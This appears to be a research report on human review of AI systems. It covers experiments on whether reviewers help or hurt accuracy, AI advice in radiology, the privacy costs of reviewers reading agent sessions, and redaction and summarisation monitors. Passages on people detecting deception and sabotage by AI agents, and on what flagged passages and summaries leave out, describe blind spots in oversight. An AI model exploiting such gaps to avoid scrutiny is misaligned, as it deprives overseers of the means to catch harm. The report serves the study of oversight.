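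The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%. By a rough calculation from these shares, using the people's answer every time would have corrected about 29% of the model's errors and replaced about 40% of its right answers with wrong ones.

Even the 8.9% is hard to use, because somebody has to identify those questions without knowing the answers. The model's confidence was little help, because it was often similar whether the model was right or wrong. On the deception questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

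Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came on questions the model had got right, where participants improved by 17.4 points, compared with 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. The smaller improvement could be due to chance. Participants also tended to choose the first answer even when the second was right.

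The suggestions mostly led people to agree with the model when it was right, which adds nothing if its answer is already available. A useful reviewer has to do better on the questions the model gets wrong.

In the second method, the model split each question into parts, and people answered the parts where its confidence was lowest. This helped with some tasks, such as questions about long texts, but not with detecting deception. When participants had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model split the conversation into parts based on its topic, such as gardening advice. None of the parts covered whether the AI was being deceptive, so participants never considered it.

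These participants were not experts. Specialists would probably have corrected more errors on the scientific questions, but a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would also have made fewer errors.

### Do people reject warnings they should accept?

In some settings, people seem to resist correct AI judgments that confidently accuse someone of lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident were true. Each account came with a verdict that participants believed was from an AI lie detector. The researchers had simulated the verdicts so that they were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

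The study reports performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher score for truthfulness than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts had one of 0.76, so they made its verdicts considerably less useful. Those who saw the inaccurate detector's verdicts did about as badly as the detector, with an AUC of 0.57 compared with its 0.54.

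Participants mainly disagreed with the detector when it judged an account to be a lie. On a 100-point scale, they moved these verdicts about 19 points towards truthful on average, but moved verdicts of truth only about five points towards lying. They made the largest adjustments to the most confident verdicts of lying. Extreme scores leave more room for adjustment, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because participants' adjustments did not grow with the detector's confidence when it called an account true.

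Loconte and colleagues found that participants who thought they were better than the detector departed more from its judgments. They also point to the social risk of calling someone a liar and a theory that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious.

A reviewer could face a similar decision when an automatic check reports that an agent is sabotaging a project. If she finds the accusation hard to believe, she may dismiss the warnings that matter most. But people risk little socially by accusing a program, so they may be less reluctant to accept such a warning. The study also had no group that judged the accounts without a detector, so it does not show whether the advice improved people's judgments.

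### Do better models lead to better finished work?

If people limit the quality of the final work, better models should improve that work less than expected. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly assigned them to do tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing a statistical test, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Good work earned a bonus, and experienced professionals graded the results out of seven.

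On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged a grade of 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. When Merali had the models do these tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and the best averaged above six. But people who worked with the models got about 4.35 whichever model they used.

| | Model alone | People with the model | Difference |
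|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 | people added 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Strongest models | about 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 | people lost 0.7 to 1.7 |

The pattern in these grades resembles what the accuracy formula gives when *f* and *r* add up to 1, although the grades aren't simply right or wrong. In that case, the final result doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. This happens, for example, when a reviewer ignores the AI and always uses her own answer.

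Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the model. Some may have used better models to finish sooner, since each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Others may have asked for help with only parts of a task and never seen the complete answer the model would have given. In that case, they failed to ask for good work rather than making it worse. The results also don't rule out a modest improvement with better models, because fairly few people used each one.

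The study tested professionals using AI to do their own work, not novices reviewing an AI system for safety. Participants were not comparing a proposed action with a rule or looking for sabotage, so the study provides no false alarm rate or catch rate for a reviewer. It does show that a person with relevant experience can prevent a better model from producing a better result.

### Does expertise solve the problem?

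Experts should overrule fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones than novices. But they also have to combine their own knowledge with the AI's output, which is hard.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, and others with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

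The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI was highly confident, but made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate.

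Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray and often on the same features.

A simplified version of their model shows how these errors interact. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If she treats it as new but gives it only half weight, she multiplies the odds by two (the square root of four), which raises them to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance.

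| What the AI reacted to | Correct chance of disease | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 31% | 47% |
| A separate finding that she missed | 64% | 47% |

If the AI reacted to the same shadow, it told her nothing new and she should have stayed at 31%. If it found something else, she should have gone up to 64%. She moves too far in the first case and not far enough in the second, and she can't tell from the AI's estimate alone which case she is in. Telling her to trust the AI more would make the first error worse, and telling her to trust it less would make the second worse.

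Agarwal and colleagues show that people who give an AI's prediction too little weight still learn something from it, so underweighting alone cannot make them worse off for seeing it, but double-counting evidence can. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise concludes that an informative prediction can lead to worse decisions when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. People other than radiologists also underweight AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on AI recommendations in which people relied on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

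Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best for them to handle many more cases with the AI. The experiment used an algorithm from 2019, so the exact division would differ today.

Other research finds that radiologists trust AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

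These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a radiologist who underweights an accurate AI will still often be misled when the AI is wrong. The difference in how the AI presented its advice may also matter, because a definite rating is easier to adopt than a probability.

The mammogram figures fit the accuracy formula. Anyone who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right in 70% of cases. Very experienced readers would have averaged about 71%, one point better, and inexperienced readers about 62%, eight points worse. By the same calculation, even the very experienced readers would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

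This comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers if the wrong suggestions were attached to unusually difficult cases. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) raises this problem about its own results. Those results also show that radiologists are more resilient to wrong AI predictions than non-radiologists. Expert review therefore still seems to become harmful once the AI is accurate enough, but at a higher level of accuracy than non-expert review.

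Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists in the same hospital system rejected half of the clots that the program flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Rejection rates alone don't show who was right, but if the radiologists saw similar patients, they can't all have been making the best use of the program. A hospital that looked only at their average performance could miss that some were improving the results and others were making them worse.

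### Where do people add value?

People add most when they have information that the AI system lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the patient's clinical history improved radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. The history included the reason for the examination, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. A developer could reduce this advantage by giving the system more of the same information.

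People can also make different errors from the AI's. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the majority of participants did slightly better than the model, with 83.3% right compared with 81.7%. They were good at recognising manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. In a task about sabotage by AI agents, people noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, and the model detected harmful steps hidden among routine operations. People did worse than the model overall on that task, but a system that assigned each case to whichever was better suited to it could have done better than either.

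Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on breast cancer screening by Leibig and colleagues, in which radiologists and AI together did better than either alone.

Dividing a task between a person and AI may work better than having the person check everything. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI had separate parts of the work. They caution that this comparison across experiments was exploratory, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Only three experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to settle the question.

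The timing of the AI's help may also matter. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep. The specialists received the AI's help either from the start or only after marking a recording themselves, as a quality check. When the help came afterwards and included information about how the AI had reached its findings, median performance was about 30% better than with unexplained help.

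A specialist who has already marked the recording can't just copy the AI's answer, so she is more likely to notice where the two disagree. But she has to do the whole task first, and this approach took more time in the study. The study was also small, and it measured success against the standard used to train the AI, which favours the AI. It found that specialists with AI did better than specialists without it, but it did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

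### Can review be worthwhile if it lowers accuracy?

The accuracy formula counts every error equally, so it can make a useful reviewer look harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, the attentive reviewer made the right decision on 960. A system that approved everything would have been right on 980. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would therefore dismiss her, even though approving everything would let through all 20 harmful requests.

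But she stopped 15 harmful actions at the cost of refusing 35 harmless ones. If *H* is the average cost of an error that she prevents and *K* the average cost of one that she introduces, review reduces total losses when

(1 − *a*) × *r* × *H* > *a* × *f* × *K*

The attentive reviewer is worth having if a harmful action does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless refusal, before counting the cost of her time. She is well worth having if the action deletes a colleague's work. The reviewer who lowered a system's accuracy from 95% to 87.5% would be worth having only if a harmful action did more than 4.75 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

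Even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average, an organisation may want to involve people who reduce the number of very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful.

This argument supports review only if people catch the serious errors. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong. One of those errors would cost $1 million and the others $100 each. The reviewer makes 95 right answers wrong, which also costs $100 each, or $9,500 in total. She corrects 40% of the ordinary errors, which saves about $2,000. If she also has a 40% chance of catching the million-dollar error, she saves another $400,000 on average. But if that error is in a script she can't interpret, she never catches it, and her review loses the organisation about $7,500. The overall share of errors she corrects is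 almost the same in both cases.

Serious errors may be easier to catch than other errors when they look alarming, such as a payment with too many zeros, or harder, especially if an attacker has disguised them. The average rate at which reviewers catch all errors is therefore a poor guide to how often they catch serious ones.

The reviewer's own errors can also be serious. If she can only refuse an action or send it back, a false alarm usually causes a delay, though blocking an urgent security fix could do much more harm. A reviewer who replaces the AI's decision with her own can do as much harm as the AI. For example, a radiologist who overrules a correct warning of a blood clot may leave a patient untreated.

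Vaccaro and colleagues note that many experiments in their 2024 analysis measured performance by overall accuracy alone. Those experiments can show that people lowered accuracy, but not whether the errors they prevented were worse than the ones they introduced.

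## Whose private information do human reviewers see?

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake has to see the material under review, and some of it will be private. Suppose that a user asks an agent to book her trip to a conference from the details in her inbox. The agent finds the invitation, reads her messages with a friend who is coming along, copies both passport numbers from scans, signs in to an airline's website and pays. The record of this one task may hold:

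- every message the agent opened, including those that had nothing to do with the trip;
- passport numbers and dates of birth, both hers and her friend's;
- her card number and billing address;
- a password, or the cookie (a small file) that keeps her signed in to the airline's website;
- screenshots of the pages the agent visited, with whatever else was on the screen;
- facts about other people, such as a colleague's message that he can't attend because he is starting chemotherapy.

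The user gave the agent access to her inbox, but the colleague who emailed her never agreed to that. He wrote only to her and has no way of knowing that a human reviewer might read his message.

Real services collect records much like this one. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company's Gemini assistant can collect emails and files from connected apps, contacts, call and message logs, and the model's "thinking steps". When Gemini works in a remote browser, it can also collect screen captures and cookies with sign-in information. Human reviewers see only some of what Google collects, but the company asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

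### Why does an agent's record reveal more than a chatbot question?

A person who asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to get to Lisbon chooses every word she types and reveals little more than that she may be going there. If she gives an agent access to her inbox, the agent chooses which emails to read. A search for "Lisbon" could turn up a hotel receipt from an earlier trip with somebody her family doesn't know about, and she may never learn that the agent opened it. Google warns that its assistant in the Chrome browser may use page content that the user cannot see.

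Facts can also reveal more when combined. Many companies have the user's home address, but a reviewer who sees it with her flight dates can tell when her home will be empty. The agent's notes on its own reasoning may add information that isn't in any message. If the agent writes that she probably wants an aisle seat because she is pregnant, the record now contains a guess about her health, which may be wrong.

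Passwords and cookies pose a different risk, because someone who obtains them may be able to use the account. Developers can keep some of this material out of the record. Users of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, since withdrawn, took control of the browser to sign in, and the system captured no screenshots while they typed. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users of the current browser feature to enter credentials through a secure sign-in flow and never to paste passwords or payment details into the conversation.

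This works for passwords because the agent can be signed in without knowing them. But it has to read the passport number to fill in the airline's form, and it can't tell that the colleague's message is irrelevant without reading at least part of it.

### Who sees someone else's data?

When the user answers the agent's permission prompts herself, she sees her own mail, which she could already read, so having her approve each action adds almost no exposure. The privacy problem arises when somebody else reviews the session.

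That person may be a colleague. An employee may set up a ChatGPT account herself and later find that her employer manages it, for example because the employer has claimed its web domain. The employer's administrator may then gain access to data associated with the account, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. A colleague can do more harm with some facts than a stranger can, because he knows the people involved. For example, a manager might remember the news about chemotherapy when deciding on a promotion, while it would mean little to a contractor abroad.

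The compliance logs OpenAI offered companies for ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. An employer's reviewer could have read an employee's request to book a trip without seeing the pages the agent visited. Leaving out the actions protected the privacy of employees and their correspondents, but it also kept reviewers from finding out what the agent had done.

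The developer's own staff usually don't know the user, but they can see sessions from very many people. This helps them recognise recurring faults, but it also gives them access to the most private material.

Developers often outsource some of the review to contractors. The contractor's employees see the same content, but the developer has less control over who they are, where they work and what they can copy. The user deals with the developer and may never have heard of the contractor.

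### How does a session reach a reviewer's screen?

The exposure begins when the agent gathers more during a session than the task requires. If it opens 30 messages to find one invitation, the other 29 may also become part of the record.

The service then saves a log, which copies material that was previously only in the inbox. A thief who breaks into the service can take this copy without touching the user's email. The user may also forget the copy exists. According to Google, deleting something in a connected app doesn't delete it from Gemini's activity record, so she could delete her colleague's message and still leave a copy there.

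The service selects sessions from the log for review. In a random sample, almost all sessions will involve no wrongdoing. An automatic check can flag suspicious sessions instead, but one that looks for references to drugs or self-harm may well pick out people who are ill or in distress. A user can also trigger a review by sending feedback. If a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves her activity and then sends feedback, Google also collects her last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. She may not realize that she is sharing all of this when she complains about a bad flight.

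Once the session is on a reviewer's screen, technical controls offer less protection. The reviewer can remember what they read, photograph the screen or recognise somebody they know. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a similar step for data used to improve its models. But removing the account name does not make an inbox anonymous, because the user's name is in the greeting of nearly every message and the colleague's name is at the bottom of his. Companies therefore also try to filter out sensitive details, but these methods also have limits.

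The last risk is that a copy of the chat remains after the review. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. It says this is because the chats are no longer connected to her account. Disconnecting the copy makes it harder for a reviewer to learn whose it is, but it also means that deleting the original leaves the copy in place.

### How many people does a 1% sample expose?

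Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and reviewers spend three minutes on each one they read. Reading a random 1% would mean reviewing 100,000 sessions a day, which would take 625 people working eight hours each without a break. The need for so many reviewers may help explain why companies use contractors.

The table shows the effect of reading fewer sessions. The last column gives the chance that, over a year, reviewers read at least one session from a person who uses the service once a day. If they read a share *s* of sessions at random, this chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)³⁶⁵.

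| Share of sessions reviewed | Sessions a day | Hours a day | Chance of review within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 500 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50 | 3.6% |

Over a year, a 1% sample of sessions will include nearly every daily user. If the service keeps reviewed sessions for three years, it will eventually hold about 110 million of them. And if an average agent session contains messages from five other people, reviewers also read messages from half a million correspondents every day, though some of these people will appear more than once.

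Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare harm. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, or 1,000 a day. Reviewers who read a random 1% of sessions will find about ten of these a day, and will read about 10,000 sessions for each one.

Now suppose the reviewers read only the sessions flagged by an automatic check, which catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 900 harmful sessions and about 50,000 harmless ones. The reviewers read about half as many sessions as before and see 90 times as many harmful ones, but about 98% of the sessions they read still belong to people who did nothing wrong. The check also misses 100 harmful sessions a day, and the reviewers would need to read some sessions at random to find out what those look like.

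### What have reviewers reported seeing?

The best-documented cases come from people who reviewed recordings, chats and video to improve products. In 2019, a contractor who worked on Apple's voice assistant, Siri, told the *Guardian* that he and his colleagues heard recordings of medical information, criminal activities and sexual encounters (Engadget, *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings*, 2019). According to MIT Technology Review, the reviewers transcribed a sample of recordings and graded whether the user had activated Siri deliberately, whether Siri could help and whether its response was appropriate. This was quality control, with no stated aim of preventing harm.

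According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Apple replied that the recordings came from only about 1% of Siri activations, lasted a few seconds and were not linked to users' Apple IDs. But the contractor said that location, contact details and app data accompanied the recordings. If both statements are true, a reviewer could sometimes have identified the speaker without an Apple ID. Apple had not made the practice clear in its terms and conditions. In August 2019, it said that its contractors would stop listening.

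Other companies did much the same. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, recalls reports from that year that Amazon had thousands of employees and contractors transcribing clips from its Alexa assistant. Microsoft's contractors often heard children who had accidentally activated voice features on Xbox consoles. These children had not chosen to share anything, so relying on user consent is not enough to protect privacy, even for simple voice recordings.

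In 2025, four contract workers told *Business Insider* that they had reviewed users' chats with Meta's AI to help improve it. Smith writes that users sent real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos, and talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner. The workers said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Two of the four had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

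Meta answered that it has strict policies on access to personal data and that, for contractors, "we intentionally limit what personal information they see". It also acknowledged that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information as part of their work. These projects would make little sense without such information, so even a company that wants to remove all of it cannot always do so.

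In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published an investigation into footage from Meta's smart glasses. Workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, labelled this footage to train the AI system behind the glasses. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one of them said (Fortune, March 2026). Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* also mentions bank details in the footage. Another worker described people undressing or using the toilet, apparently without knowing that the glasses were recording (Kanchwala, 2026).

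Kanchwala writes that Meta said people may review interactions with its AI, but did not directly address how such footage had reached the workers. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama about two months after the investigation. Ending the contract does not by itself reduce what reviewers see, since another contractor can do the same work.

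The glasses are the closest case to the colleague in the inbox example, because they record people other than the customer. A lawsuit in the United States challenges Meta's claim that it designed the glasses for privacy. According to Fortune (2026), a lawyer in the case said that many people who had never bought or used the glasses had complained of being recorded, and that the amended complaint calls them "bystanders". A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

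All of this evidence comes from a small number of workers, most of them anonymous. They agree on the kinds of material reviewers saw, and in their published replies the companies mostly defended their procedures without denying that reviewers saw such material. But workers remember and report the most shocking items, so their accounts don't show how often a typical reviewer encounters one.

The cases also don't show how much private information safety review exposes, because the reviews were done for product quality or training. A safety reviewer would read the same kinds of chats, but if an automatic check selected the sessions, the reviewer would probably see fewer of them, and more disturbing ones. The reviewer's employer may also need to know whose session it is. Apple could grade Siri's answers without knowing the speaker's name, but a company has to identify an abusive user's account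 to suspend it.

### What do the companies' terms allow?

As of late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow people to read some content from personal accounts to improve their models. OpenAI also lists investigations of abuse or security incidents, support and troubleshooting, and legal matters as reasons for access. Its readers may be its own authorised staff or those of outside service providers. OpenAI limits access to people who need it, requires training and logs each access. Anthropic limits access for model training to a small number of staff. Google says that reviewers, including those of its service providers, read "a subset" of chats, so users have little idea how likely their own chats are to be read.

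Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives different retention periods for different uses. The table compares these periods with the other companies' terms.

| | Review to improve models | If the user opts out | How long the company keeps content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unless the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting | People may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public | Reviewed chats for up to three years; unreviewed chats for 72 hours if the setting is off |
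| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | People may still read chats for abuse, security, support and legal reasons | Deleted chats for up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Only if the user allows it | The company may still use flagged chats for safety work | Deleted chats for up to 30 days; flagged chats for up to two years; de-identified training data for up to five years |

OpenAI's exceptions cover chats that it has already separated from the user's account, or must keep for security or legal reasons. In each case, the opt-out applies to product improvement and doesn't rule out review for safety work. There is a good reason for this, since people who wanted to use the service to commit fraud would otherwise opt out. But it means that users of these services have no guarantee that their sessions will never be read by a person.

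The opt-out can also be harder to use with an agent than with a chatbot. If a Gemini user turns off "Keep activity", she loses the remote browser and the connection to Google Workspace, which lets Gemini look things up in her email. So she would have to leave the setting on for Gemini to book a trip using details from her email. Gemini can also operate some apps on an Android phone, and it takes screenshots that may show anything visible in the app. Google says that when the setting is on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and the company uses them to improve its services.

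Companies may also keep data from agents for longer. OpenAI gave itself up to 90 days to remove deleted chats and screenshots from ChatGPT agent, three times as long as for ordinary chats. It had set the same period for an earlier agent, Operator, and said this was necessary for safety and to combat misuse, according to *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot, so investigators may well need more time, but its records also contain more private information.

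Businesses generally get stricter privacy terms. OpenAI does not use their content to improve its models by default, and some of Anthropic's business customers had arrangements under which the company kept none of their data. In June 2026, Anthropic ended these arrangements for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look harmless, so a check that examines one request at a time, with no record of earlier ones, would miss the pattern.

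Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, and longer if its systems flag them or the law requires it. The company says no staff can read them by default. It says a small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags possible harm, and that a log they cannot alter records each access. These controls would make casual browsing much harder than in the cases above, but customers must still accept a stored copy that did not exist before.

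The policy covered six models by November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some eligible customers can use three of them without data retention for their own internal applications. This exception lasts until Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data on infrastructure they control. It suggests that Anthropic accepts some loss of monitoring when a customer's legal or privacy obligations are strict enough.

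Under Meta's terms for the glasses, according to The Decoder, Meta stores voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent. But the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video to work, and the user can't turn this processing off. Meta can also share that data with third parties. A user who doesn't consent to the storage of recordings may wrongly conclude that no data leaves the glasses.

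### Do people share less when they expect a reviewer?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all advise users to be careful with sensitive information. Reviewers would see less of this information if people followed the advice. The Meta cases show that many don't, but not why. Some users may not have known that anyone would read their chats, and others may have known but not minded.

The workers' accounts also can't show how many people held something back, because reviewers see only what users typed. Human review could therefore have a large effect on what people share, even though reviewers still see intimate material.

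Most of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. This is only indirect evidence of how they feel about human reviewers seeing it, because the question did not ask about reviewers and the practitioners may have been worried about the agent's mistakes or about attackers.

Researchers could separate these reasons with an experiment that gives people the same agent and the same tasks, but tells a randomly chosen half that a person might read the session. They could compare which accounts people connected, what they deleted beforehand and whether the agent completed the tasks. Comparing people who opt out of review with people who don't would be much less informative, because those who opt out probably already care more about privacy.

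If expecting review does make people share less, safety could improve or worsen. A user who withholds her card number reduces the harm from a leak, and loses nothing if she can pay another way. But if she hides the messages that mention her wheelchair, the agent may book a hotel with no lift, and the reviewer can't spot the mistake either because the record doesn't mention the wheelchair.

People could also move to a service that nobody reviews. Those with something to hide, such as an illness or a crime, have the strongest reason to do so. The remaining sessions would then be less representative, and reviewers might find fewer harmful sessions only because harmful users had left.

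People who email the user cannot adjust in the same way. Her colleague would have to know that she uses an agent, which service it runs on and what her settings are before he could decide whether to mention his illness. If he didn't know this, he would have to leave his illness out of every email he writes to be safe.

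## Can people review AI systems while seeing less?

Companies can reduce what reviewers see, without relying on users to censor themselves, by masking details, showing only part of a session, or replacing sessions with summaries or statistics. They can also review only people who have agreed to it, and limit who may open a record and for how long. These measures all protect some private information, but they can also hide evidence a reviewer needs.

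### What does masking hide when an agent pays an invoice?

Redaction replaces identifying details, such as names and account numbers, with labels before a reviewer sees the record. It works well when those details don't affect the reviewer's decision. For example, a reviewer can often tell that an agent deleted the wrong file without knowing whose file it was.

Suppose an agent pays a shop's bills and an outside contractor reviews the larger payments. The shop's printing firm, Harbour Print, has always used an account ending in 0482. The shop now receives an email that seems to come from the firm, with an invoice for €4,800 payable to an account ending in 7731, which belongs to a thief. The agent is about to pay it.

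| What the reviewer sees | If the invoice is genuine | If it comes from the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Full details and past payments | Pay Harbour Print, account 0482 (usual account: 0482) | Pay Harbour Print, account 7731 (usual account: 0482) |
| Masked details | Pay [name], account [number] | Pay [name], account [number] |
| Consistent labels | Pay supplier A, account 1 (usual account: 1) | Pay supplier A, account 2 (usual account: 1) |
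| Result of an automatic comparison | Account matches earlier payments | Account is new for this supplier |

Masking the details protects the shop and its supplier, but it also removes the evidence that the money is going to the wrong person, so the reviewer cannot tell the two requests apart.

Consistent labels keep that evidence without revealing the number. They work only if the software recognises the same account number in different formats. They also hide how a name is spelt, so if the thief had written "Harbuor Print", the reviewer would see a new supplier B and not a misspelt imitation of an old one.

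An automatic comparison reveals even less, but it covers only the problems its designers thought of, and it can't help with the first invoice from a new supplier. Genuine suppliers also change banks, so the reviewer may need to see the name Harbour Print in order to phone the company. The software could start with the masked version and reveal the name when the comparison finds a mismatch. This would expose only the suspicious payments that the comparison detects.

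### How often does automatic redaction fail?

Redaction software also has to find private details before it can mask them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study conversations in bulk. Clio first has a model summarise each conversation and leave out personally identifiable information. The researchers gave their copy 100 invented medical conversations and counted how many summaries still contained each kind of private detail.

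| Model that wrote the summaries | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |

Whether these count as failures depends on what "identifiable" means. Clio's instructions mention names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses "and so on", but not illnesses. A summary of a medical question is of little use without the illness, but people who know a patient may recognise him from his age and illness alone.

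The models in this test were small, and newer ones may do better. The small models also let through details that are private by any definition. In a second test, Annamalai and colleagues used 100 coding requests that each contained an API key, a code that works like a password between programs. The key appeared in 56% of the summaries. The requests included an instruction for the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the summarizing model more likely to keep it.

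### What do flagged passages leave out?

An automatic check can mark suspicious passages and show the reviewer only those. In the earlier example of the conference trip, the reviewer might see the payment page but not the colleague's message about chemotherapy.

An action is often harmful only because of something that happened earlier. If the check flags the payment to Harbour Print, the passage may not include the email from forty steps earlier that changed the account number.

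Missing context can also make harmless material look dangerous. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. A list of weapons and injuries is much less alarming to a reviewer who can see that it comes from a game. The classifiers also flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. Flagging these requests would direct reviewers to private material they had no good reason to read.

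### Can a model read the session for the reviewer?

A summary covers the whole session, so it can preserve context that a single passage lacks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors "computer use", in which Claude reads a screen, clicks and types.

1. A model compresses each interaction, which can include hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), into a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any real-world results.
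2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It rates potential harms and cites representative interactions.
3. A reviewer reads the report. If she agrees that it suggests a violation, she checks the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

Summarising the summaries helps reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button may be part of a website test, but thousands of them may be advertising fraud. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover such attempts.

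Anthropic staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. With 2% incomplete, a million interactions would produce about 20,000 summaries with serious omissions. Reviewers open the originals only when a report looks suspicious, so the procedure is better at catching false accusations than missed harm. For the Harbour Print payment, "paid a supplier's invoice" would be an accurate summary that gave the reviewer no reason to look further.

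A summary can still identify somebody. Sumers and colleagues therefore apply the same access controls to summaries as to the original text.

### How does Clio turn conversations into statistics?

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, normally shows analysts only groups of conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
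2. Software converts the topic summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. A model arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

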